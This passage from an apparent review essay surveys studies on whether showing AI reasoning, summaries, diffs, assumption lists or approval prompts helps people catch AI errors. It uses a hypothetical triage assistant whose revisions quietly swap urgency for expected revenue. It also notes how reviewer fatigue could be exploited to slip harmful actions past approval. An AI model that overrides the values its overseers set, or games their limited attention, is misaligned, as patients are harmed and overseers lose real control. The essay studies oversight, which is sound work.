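| Agreement with the AI, personality fit also known | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
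| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants agreed with the AI less often after learning about personality fit, but agreement fell by about 9 points among those who saw reasoning, compared with 11.5 points among those who didn't. Those who saw reasoning also gained less accuracy from the extra information. Participants had to commit to a decision before seeing the recommendation, so they could not have used the AI to avoid thinking about the candidate. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to agreement, which counts against the idea that people are impressed by length alone.

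The hospital's reviewer is in a similar position. The reviewer knows that the hospital has promised to treat the most urgent cases first, but the assistant's reasoning does not account for this promise. As with the job candidates, the AI's conclusion can follow sensibly from everything it considered and still be wrong. The reviewer's task is in one way harder, because participants could see the missing rating and knew that the AI lacked it, while nobody would tell the reviewer what the assistant had left out.

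But a missing fact differs from a wrong priority. Participants and the AI had the same goal, to identify the candidates who should be hired, and the AI gave no argument for ignoring personality fit. The triage assistant does give an argument for removing urgency, which could make the omission easier to notice, because the reviewer sees the word "urgency", or easier to accept, because it comes with a justification.

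The reasoning in the experiment was also more one-sided than an actual trace. Chen, Gao and Liang say AI reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might help people judge it, but they had a model rewrite the original reasoning before participants saw it. For the extensive version, they told the model to give three reasons for the final decision, written as if it were still working out what to do. For the brief version, they told it to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The results therefore show how a tidy argument affects knowledgeable people. A messier trace might have given them more grounds for doubt.

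### Summaries and full traces

Visible reasoning can also raise trust without improving people's work. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and a chatbot that got five of them right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third group read the full reasoning trace and could then click a button to reveal the answer.

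| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw summaries trusted the chatbot more than people who saw only answers, but solved no more problems. The summaries may still have changed their decisions, because with a chatbot that is right half the time, someone who accepts one more right answer and one more wrong answer ends up with the same score. But there was no sign that the summaries helped people recognize their mistakes. In all three groups, participants were only slightly more confident about the problems they had solved than about the ones they had got wrong.

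Full traces seem to have done harm, since people who read them solved about 0.7 fewer problems and were just as pleased with their performance. But this comparison is seriously flawed because the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that shows its complete traces, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally well, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote and what kinds of mistakes they made. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to click to see the answer. Any of these differences could explain the lower score. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5.

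Participants' accounts suggest that many relied on the reasoning instead of thinking for themselves. In the full-trace group, 35% described the chatbot as their main source of answers, and only 21% said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Among participants who saw summaries, the shares were 28% and 29%. One reader of full traces complained that the responses were "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to shorten them.

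Trust may not be the main reason people overrated themselves. Participants who found the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable overestimated their scores more, and once Fernandes and colleagues took this into account, trust no longer clearly predicted overestimation. They suggest that people mistake the pleasure of reading fluent text for their own understanding. The evidence for this is weak, because participants rated trust and enjoyment at the end of the session and the two ratings were strongly correlated. If they are right, asking reviewers whether they trust the AI would not be enough to reveal overconfidence.

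### Flawed reasons and confident wording

People become somewhat more suspicious of an answer when the reasons given for it are bad. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation. Agreement was higher, at 83.3%, when the explanation was consistent, and slightly lower, at 69.7%, when it contradicted itself. These averages include answers that came with links to sources.

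The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference may come partly from the three questions involved. Even when the explanation contradicted the answer, most people accepted the answer. The result is only mildly encouraging for catching value errors. The assistant's reasons for changing the triage policy fit together well because each revision builds on the previous ones. A reviewer looking for contradictions within the reasoning might find none, since the conflict is with the hospital's priorities, which may never appear in the reasoning.

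Tone can matter about as much as content. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to decide whether to accept six AI answers to factual questions. Each answer came with a step-by-step justification, and half of these contained a deliberate factual or logical flaw. Some justifications ended with a sentence expressing the AI's certainty or doubt about its thinking.

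Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. They accepted 91% of answers when the AI said nothing about its certainty, 96% when it sounded certain and 84% when it sounded doubtful. A single sentence of doubt lowered acceptance by 7 points, nearly as much as a mistake in the reasoning. Presenting the rationale immediately, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people per format, the study could have missed a modest effect.

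The 86% figure is not a rate of overreliance, because a flawed rationale can still lead to a correct answer. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the rationale places Miami in California but correctly concludes that Miami is not on the West Coast, so anyone who accepted the answer was right to do so. The study also had no group without a rationale, so it cannot show whether seeing one raises trust. It does suggest that reviewers should ignore how sure the assistant sounds, particularly if its designers can change this with one line of instructions.

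In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's advice was always correct, and participants saw it alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that described features of a different style. People with correct explanations classified 92.5% of the buildings correctly, compared with 87.9% for people who saw only the advice and 86.0% for people with incorrect explanations. People working without AI classified 60.8% correctly. Trust in the AI was slightly higher with either kind of explanation than with advice alone.

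Incorrect explanations therefore did little immediate damage, because most people accepted the advice anyway. The researchers had also expected incorrect explanations to make people worse at classifying buildings later without help, but the results did not support this. On the unaided test, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, about the same as the 65.4% for people who had seen only the advice.

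However, people who had seen incorrect explanations were worse at describing what distinguished the three styles, scoring 54.6% compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the advice. They had apparently picked up some of the wrong criteria while choosing mostly correct answers. If something similar happens with values, a reviewer who reads several arguments that treat price as a measure of benefit might start to judge the policy by that standard. Spitzer and colleagues did not test this, and people probably give up a moral commitment less easily than a vague idea of what Art Deco looks like. But reviewers who see only the final output avoid this risk.

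### Persuasion or better judgment?

Higher trust is not always a problem. If visible reasoning leads reviewers to accept more sound outputs and reject just as many faulty ones, their judgment has improved. Those who think it only raises trust must show that reviewers reject fewer faulty outputs as well as fewer sound ones.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides some of the data needed to check this. In the study, high-school graduates each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They were split into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answers, and the other four each saw a different kind of explanation as well. The table converts the acceptance rates from this study and the one by Kim and colleagues into the measures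 introduced earlier, counting a rejected answer as a flag.

| Study and display | Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Palod and colleagues: full trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Palod and colleagues: summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
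| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations led people to reject fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, as the trust account predicts. The values of d′ were negative, meaning that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations brought d′ closer to zero, so they did not make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

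Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures fit this description better for one-sided arguments than for traces. People who read full traces rejected as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and far fewer right ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so traces could easily raise or lower the rejection rate for wrong answers by ten points.

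Other results from the same study support the view that visible reasoning mainly raises trust. When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said that the trace had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants' sense that they understood the reasoning was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right, although they may also have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. They said that one-sided arguments helped them understand in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for full traces, even though a different model had written these arguments afterwards and they could not have shown how the first model reached its answer.

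The effect of reasoning may also depend on what the reader knows. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a full trace and 46.7% without one. Those who said they knew the solution judged 63.6% correctly with a trace and 80.0% without one. Similarly, in the hiring experiment, reasoning modestly improved accuracy as long as participants knew no more than the AI. However, Palod and colleagues chose problems too hard for most participants, so few people said they knew a solution, and those who saw only a summary of the trace did almost as well as those who saw none.

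Even in the hiring experiment, the harm was small. When participants knew about personality fit, seeing extensive reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4.4 percentage points. Knowing about fit still improved their accuracy by 15 points. That gain was 3.2 points smaller than without reasoning, but the difference overstates the harm. The researchers measured the gain from the first phase to the second, and people who saw reasoning had done somewhat better in the first phase, which left them less room to improve.

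On the other hand, oversight depends on the cases where people disagree with the AI. Participants who saw no reasoning went against its recommendation for 22.7% of candidates, compared with 18.3% for those who saw extensive reasoning, or about a fifth fewer disagreements. Whether this matters for a triage policy depends on which disagreements disappear. Fewer objections to harmless formatting changes would save time, but the review would fail its purpose if people stopped objecting to revision 6.

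A more basic limitation is that participants in most of these studies had to make a decision or solve a problem, and nobody asked them to search the reasoning for faults. They could earn money or finish sooner by accepting a plausible answer. People who do search may be much harder to persuade. In the study by Lim and colleagues, where the task was to find errors, participants flagged more than 90% of faulty solutions in every format. But those were errors of fact and logic, which a careful reader can find without knowing what anyone values. Chen, Gao and Liang might have removed the effect of the reasoning by telling the hiring managers to look for candidates whose personality rating should overturn the AI's recommendation, but they did not try this.

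## The case that it depends on how cheap the steps are to check

The third position is that steps help only when they are easy to check, because looking for faults takes effort and someone who can simply accept a plausible answer may not bother.

### Why people skip checks

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. Someone who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer or accept it. The first two take effort, while accepting takes almost none but risks a mistake. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, often without noticing. An explanation changes their choice only if it makes checking much easier, and in many earlier experiments it didn't. For example, comparing an AI's argument with a passage of text takes about as long as reading the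 passage and answering the question yourself.

The paper gives no formula, but a simple version of the idea is that people check an output if

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of missing it > effort of checking

Suppose the hospital's reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the triage policy is faulty and an 80% chance that a check would reveal the fault. The reviewer would give up ten hours to avoid approving a bad policy. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes, so the reviewer will read a five-minute diff but not spend an hour on the log. If the assistant's reasons are so convincing that the reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 0.5%, a check is worth only 2.4 minutes and the reviewer skips the diff as well. Visible steps can therefore make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary. The ten-hour figure reflects only the harm to the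 reviewer of approving a bad policy, and the harm to a patient may be far greater.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

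When no path was drawn, people accepted more wrong suggestions in harder mazes. Drawing the path reduced this overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 squares wide, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check a path. The researchers had expected it to help in mazes 25 squares wide, but found no clear effect there either.

In the second experiment, some people got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who saw no path. The directions contained everything needed to find the error, but following them was too much work. This result also counts against the idea that any explanation raises trust, though a list of directions is not persuasive in the way that an argument for using price is.

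The third experiment made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. In the fourth, raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In the last, people thought explanations were worth more money when the explanations were easy to follow or the maze was hard.

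A designer has to know where the maze's walls are to turn the line blue, and everyone agrees on where they are. But software could mark the deletion of urgency in red only if someone had specified that urgency must stay. A cumulative diff doesn't need that specification, because it shows every change from the original and leaves the reviewer to decide which ones matter.

The format of the steps also matters when people check the kind of reasoning that language models produce. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check ten solutions each to grade-school word problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive formats, in which they moved through color-coded text one step at a time, stepped through lines of simplified computer code, or followed a diagram with arrows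 from each result to the numbers used to calculate it. All four formats presented the same reasoning, but the interactive ones added a summary of the problem.

Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Students who used the diagram judged 85.6% correctly and found the faulty step 85.2% of the time. The other two formats came in between. Students with the diagram were also about seven seconds faster per solution, but the difference was not statistically significant.

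The first of these scores is a poor measure of whether students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The figures for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, since rejecting everything doesn't help a student locate the error. But the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which looks like a copying mistake. The experiment also had no group that saw only the final answer, so it shows that some displays of steps are better than others, but not that people need to see steps at all.

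### Having something to check against

Making steps easier to read is not enough if people still can't tell from them whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to find out whether three colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each connection once.

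Most explanations of AI decisions don't work like this. If an AI calls a restaurant review positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the reader learns what the AI responded to but still has to judge the review. Readers are reassured by highlighted words they would have picked themselves, and can often think of an excuse for the others. Fok and Weld think it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A path through a maze is useful if it avoids the walls, even if the AI found the exit some other way. They limit this claim to people making individual decisions, and accept that truthful explanations may matter for finding faults in the AI system.

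Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of these, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow checking, and people with the AI did better than both in only three. In those three, they also did better than both when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results, so they may have judged some explanations checkable because they had helped.

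Even a good check can be one-sided. Finding that a path goes through a wall rules out that path, but a good path may still exist. Similarly, finding a flaw in the assistant's argument for a revision doesn't show that the revision is wrong.

People also need to know what a right answer would look like. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had 200 people read short biographies and decide which of five professions each person had. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI:

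difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here, a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.5.

People who saw the highlighted words were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong about an easy biography. The highlights helped less as the biographies got harder, and for the hardest ones they may have made people agree with wrong suggestions more often. The evidence is moderate because the study used only 14 biographies with wrong suggestions, and the interaction with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy.

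Zhang and colleagues point out that difficulty means something different here than in the maze experiments, where explanations helped only with the hardest mazes, so the two results need not conflict. A large maze takes more effort to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can eventually find. A biography is hard when it fits several professions, even though it takes no more effort to read than an easy one.

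Value errors can be hard to catch in either way. If the hospital's board has written that urgency comes first, finding the revenue formula is like solving a large maze, and a good display could save a lot of work. But if the board has never considered whether a slightly less urgent patient with much more to gain from treatment should go first, revision 2, which adds points for expected benefit, is more like an ambiguous biography. A clearer display can show the reviewer what changed, but not what the hospital would want.

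### Evidence without the conclusion

If people need material they can check, it may help to show them the evidence an AI has found without the AI's interpretation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this. People recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI assistant had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and given a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers varied which of these parts people saw, comparing nine kinds of assistance with no assistance and using a different group of about 72 people for each.

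The analysis focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. The assistant's verdict was right for 60.5% of them. Unassisted raters were correct 71.3% of the time when the verdict was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the verdict was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%).

Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were correct 86% of the time when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Neither search results without the selected quotations nor a debate format, in which the assistant argued for two opposite verdicts, made much difference.

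If any disagreement with the assistant's verdict counts as a flag, quotations raised d′ from about 0.85 to 1.18. Raters in these two groups never saw the verdict, so d′ here measures how well their own judgments separated the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

A rater can compare a quotation directly with the sentence, whereas the reasoning is the assistant's interpretation of the quotation. But raters who saw the fuller display had the quotations too and could have made the same comparison. Apparently they did so less once they had seen a conclusion. This suggests that an easy check is not enough if the display also gives raters a conclusion. For the triage policy, the equivalent of showing only quotations would be to show the old rule, the new rule and the board's statement about urgency side by side, without the assistant's reasons for the change.

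The benefit did not last. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a measurable difference. The full display with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. The cost-benefit account can explain why quotations stopped helping, since practiced raters can probably find good evidence quickly by themselves. It explains the harm from the full display less well, because raters could have saved effort by ignoring it. That harm fits better with the view that visible reasoning raises trust.

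Another way to make checking easier is to give people only the small parts of a task that the AI is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had the OpenAI model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answer each one, and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks with low confidence ratings, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. Another group received the whole question with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

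The table gives the accuracy of individual responses to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The suggested answers mainly helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. With subtasks, accuracy stayed close to the unassisted level in both cases, so this method avoided overreliance but had no overall benefit.

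Xu and colleagues think subtasks caused less overreliance because people answered them without seeing the model's answers. However, they also describe an interface that displayed the model's answer to each subtask. The experiment therefore can't show whether hiding the answers made a difference, and it isn't directly comparable to Google DeepMind's evidence-only display.

Its most important result for value errors comes from 17 questions about deception. Participants had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, for example by steering a user toward a harmful action. Unassisted participants were right about half the time. The subtask method produced a wrong answer to every question. The model had split the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, and none of them involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

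Someone could divide a review of the triage policy in the same way, into easy checks of the prices, the multiplication and the sorting. The policy would pass them all, but somebody would still have to ask whether expected revenue should decide who gets a bed.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with 12 people each, in which they tried to make an AI agent's work easier to check. In the first, participants used the standard version of Magentic-UI. On the question about aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated the price of a youth ticket because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. Noticing a questionable step can be easier than working out whether it matters. One person, for example, noticed that the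 agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three summaries of completed tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text explained the answer and linked to screenshots. The third, which the researchers call a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full record.

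| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People who missed errors often said the process looked reasonable. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this kind of judgment because it shows that the agent looked up the ticket prices but not that the agent invented one.

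The list of requirements and assumptions led to the best judgments, but it also took the most time, and people using it opened the full record more often. This does not fit a simple version of the cost-benefit account, in which a better display saves effort. Perhaps each check became easier, so people made more of them. The tasks may also explain the difference, because each summary came with its own three tasks and some may have been harder.

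For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record and linked each item to the relevant passages and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this design and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| | Standard design | New design | g (95% confidence interval) |
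|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new design seems to have helped people find errors faster, but with 12 participants even this result is uncertain. It did not help them find more errors, since the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. Accuracy rose slightly because false alarms fell from two to none. People who missed an error also felt more sure of themselves with the new design.

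The design may have caused some of this confidence. It displayed a green check mark next to every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. Participants also tended to check what was easiest, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. This is a serious problem for the idea that making checks easier improves oversight. If a display makes some checks much easier than others, people may spend their time on those and feel that they have reviewed the whole output.

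Still, a list of assumptions looks like one of the more promising displays for value errors. An entry such as "treats the price of a treatment as a measure of its benefit" would show the reviewer the problem in one line. In the third study, three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes. But the researchers had prepared the lists by hand. If an AI system wrote the list, it might leave out the assumption a person would object to.

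### Asking for approval

Some systems ask a person to approve individual actions during a task. Magentic-UI, for example, pauses before an action that it can't undo. Each request is small and usually needs only a yes or no, so checking it seems to take little effort, though it takes more when neither answer is right. In the first Magentic-UI study, four of the twelve participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal.

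The number of requests also matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking a reviewer who tires about too many actions can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. One filter sends the reviewer 50 actions, including eight harmful ones, and an alert reviewer stops 90% of those eight, or about seven. A more cautious filter sends 500 actions, including all ten harmful ones, but the reviewer tires and stops only five. About three harmful actions get through with the first filter and five with the second. These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on how quickly people tire. An attacker could also exploit this fatigue by hiding a harmful action among a flood of harmless requests.

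One way to save people's attention is to ask them only about cases in which the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted their fact-checking assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set of sentences. Adding the raters' votes raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could see the assistant's quotations.

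This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence barely predicted whether its judgments were right on 306 transcripts that tested for deception. Value errors could cause the same problem. The triage assistant can't learn from its task that price is a poor measure of benefit, so it might report high confidence in all six revisions.

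People can also decide in advance what an AI system must ask about. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they set controls before a coding agent starts, plan the work with it, monitor it, and review the result. The hospital could tell its assistant to ask before removing any criterion from the triage policy. The assistant would then have to stop at revision 6, however confident it was, but not at revision 4 or 5, which keep the criteria and change what they measure.

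## Whether changes are easier to check than finished work

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's revisions before they enter a shared program, then approves them or asks for corrections. The revisions appear as a diff, which shows the lines that changed. Studies of code review provide the closest evidence on how well people find faults in revisions, but the faults are mostly coding errors rather than value errors. The experiments also tend to give every participant a diff and vary its size, its order or the help that comes with it, so they don't test how the same people would have done with only the finished file.

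### What a diff leaves out

A diff program matches the lines that two versions share and marks the others. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one, so a changed line appears twice. Review tools usually show a few unchanged lines around each change. The reviewer can open the rest of the file, but needs a reason to do so.

This saves a lot of reading, but a change can look fine and still conflict with something in the hidden part of the file. Suppose the hospital's scheduling software crashes whenever a patient's record is incomplete, and the AI assistant proposes this invented fix:

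```diff
 def waiting_list(patients):
-    ready = [p for p in patients if p.arrived]
+    ready = [p for p in patients if p.arrived and p.record_complete]
     ready.sort(key=urgency_then_arrival)
     return ready
```

The old code lists every patient who has arrived, sorted by urgency. The new code keeps the sorting but lists only patients with complete records. A reviewer who sees only this change and knows it is meant to fix crashes would probably approve it. But a comment 200 lines further up gives the hospital's rule that emergency patients keep their place in the queue even if nobody has completed their records. With the change, an unconscious patient without identification disappears from the list. This is a value error because the hospital would never put complete records ahead of emergency care. Someone reading the finished file would at least scroll past the rule, though it would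 be one comment among hundreds of lines.

Reviewers can miss this kind of conflict even when the rule is right next to the code. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files without telling them that it contained two bugs. In one file, a comment specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code a few lines away left out customers at level 2. Even when this file came first in the list, only 34 of 56 reviewers found the bug.

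A diff is also bad at showing omissions. If the hospital adds an urgency category and the assistant forgets to update the sorting rule, the rule won't appear in the diff because it hasn't changed. The second bug in the experiment was an omission that was easier to spot, because the surrounding code was on the screen. The program was missing an instruction to stop after it calculated shipping costs to the UK, so it went on to double them. Fifty of the 106 reviewers noticed the bug.

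Other faults arise from how changes fit together. For example, a function may expect two values in one order while code in another file supplies them in the reverse order, though each piece looks fine on its own. Researchers call this a delocalized defect, one that people can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. The triage policy has a fault of this kind, since the argument for revision 6 depends on revision 5.

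### Small changes and separate changes

People find a larger share of the faults in small changes than in large ones. For *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, review one small code change and two large ones. Each change contained several bugs, most of which the researchers had planted. On average, participants found 59% of the bugs in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

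Some of the bugs in the large changes may have been harder to find, so the researchers also compared bugs of a single type, in which the code passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 people found such a bug. One of the large changes contained two of them. Of the 25 people who reviewed that change before the other large one, nine found the first bug and eight found the second.

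This is encouraging for a display that presents one revision at a time. But participants always reviewed the small change first, when they were fresh, and Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or people just tried less hard. Fatigue or boredom clearly played some part, since participants spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and only 21 on their second.

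Small pieces should help less when a fault is delocalized, because the reviewer has to remember one piece while reading another. The same experiment offers some evidence. Participants took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing simple arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings), but the correlation for all other defects was −0.01. The first correlation is modest and based on only six defects. Still, it suggests that reading the triage revisions one by one has a drawback, because the reviewer must remember how revision 2 defined "benefit" when revision 5 redefines it.

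Programmers often mix unrelated edits in a single change, and many of them think that separating the edits would make review easier. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 developers and students, who reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Pac-Man-style game. Some of the lines gave an enemy new behavior, and the others moved code that several enemies shared into one place. Half of the participants saw all the edits as one change, and half saw them as two separate changes. The researchers had planted three bugs, so each group of 14 could make at most 42 finds in total.

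| | One mixed change | Two separate changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Separating the changes did not help people find more bugs or finish faster, although an experiment this small could have missed a moderate benefit. Separating them may have reduced false alarms, which would mean reviewers became better at telling sound code from faulty code, since they found about as many bugs. But the numbers are tiny, and di Biase and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes. The difference in false alarms would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for the three kinds of comments they counted.

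Some reviewers in the mixed group raised false alarms because they misunderstood how the code fitted together. One complained that only one part of the program used a certain function, when several did. Another complained that the code never used a variable, although the variable controlled how many times a step repeated and a comment said so. People risk such mistakes whenever they judge a change without knowing much about what surrounds it.

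For the triage policy, this would mean putting format changes in one diff and changes to who gets priority in another. The reviewer could then approve the first quickly and concentrate on the second. But someone has to sort the revisions correctly. Revision 4, which estimates the chance of completing treatment from insurance approval, could easily end up among the technical changes because the assistant's stated reason for it is that the insurance field is the most complete.

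Changes may also be too small to review well. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analyzed 330,343 pull requests, which are changes that developers submit for review, and checked whether each changed file was later part of a bug fix. This was least common for files in pull requests of around ten files, and more common in both very small and very large ones. The researchers suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context.

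That is plausible, but the data only weakly support it. More than half of all the files were later part of a bug fix, so the measure must include many bugs unrelated to the original review. Very small changes might also be more common in parts of a program that need frequent repair.

### Order, checklists and earlier comments

The order of changes can affect what reviewers notice. Fregnan and colleagues showed some participants the file with the discount bug first and the file with the shipping bug last, and reversed the two files for others.

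| | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount bug found | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping bug found | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the discount bug but not for the shipping bug. Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes, so they probably paid less attention to the last one. The share of reviewers who found the bug fell by about two fifths. Some later papers report a 64% lower chance of finding it, but 64% is the drop in the odds.

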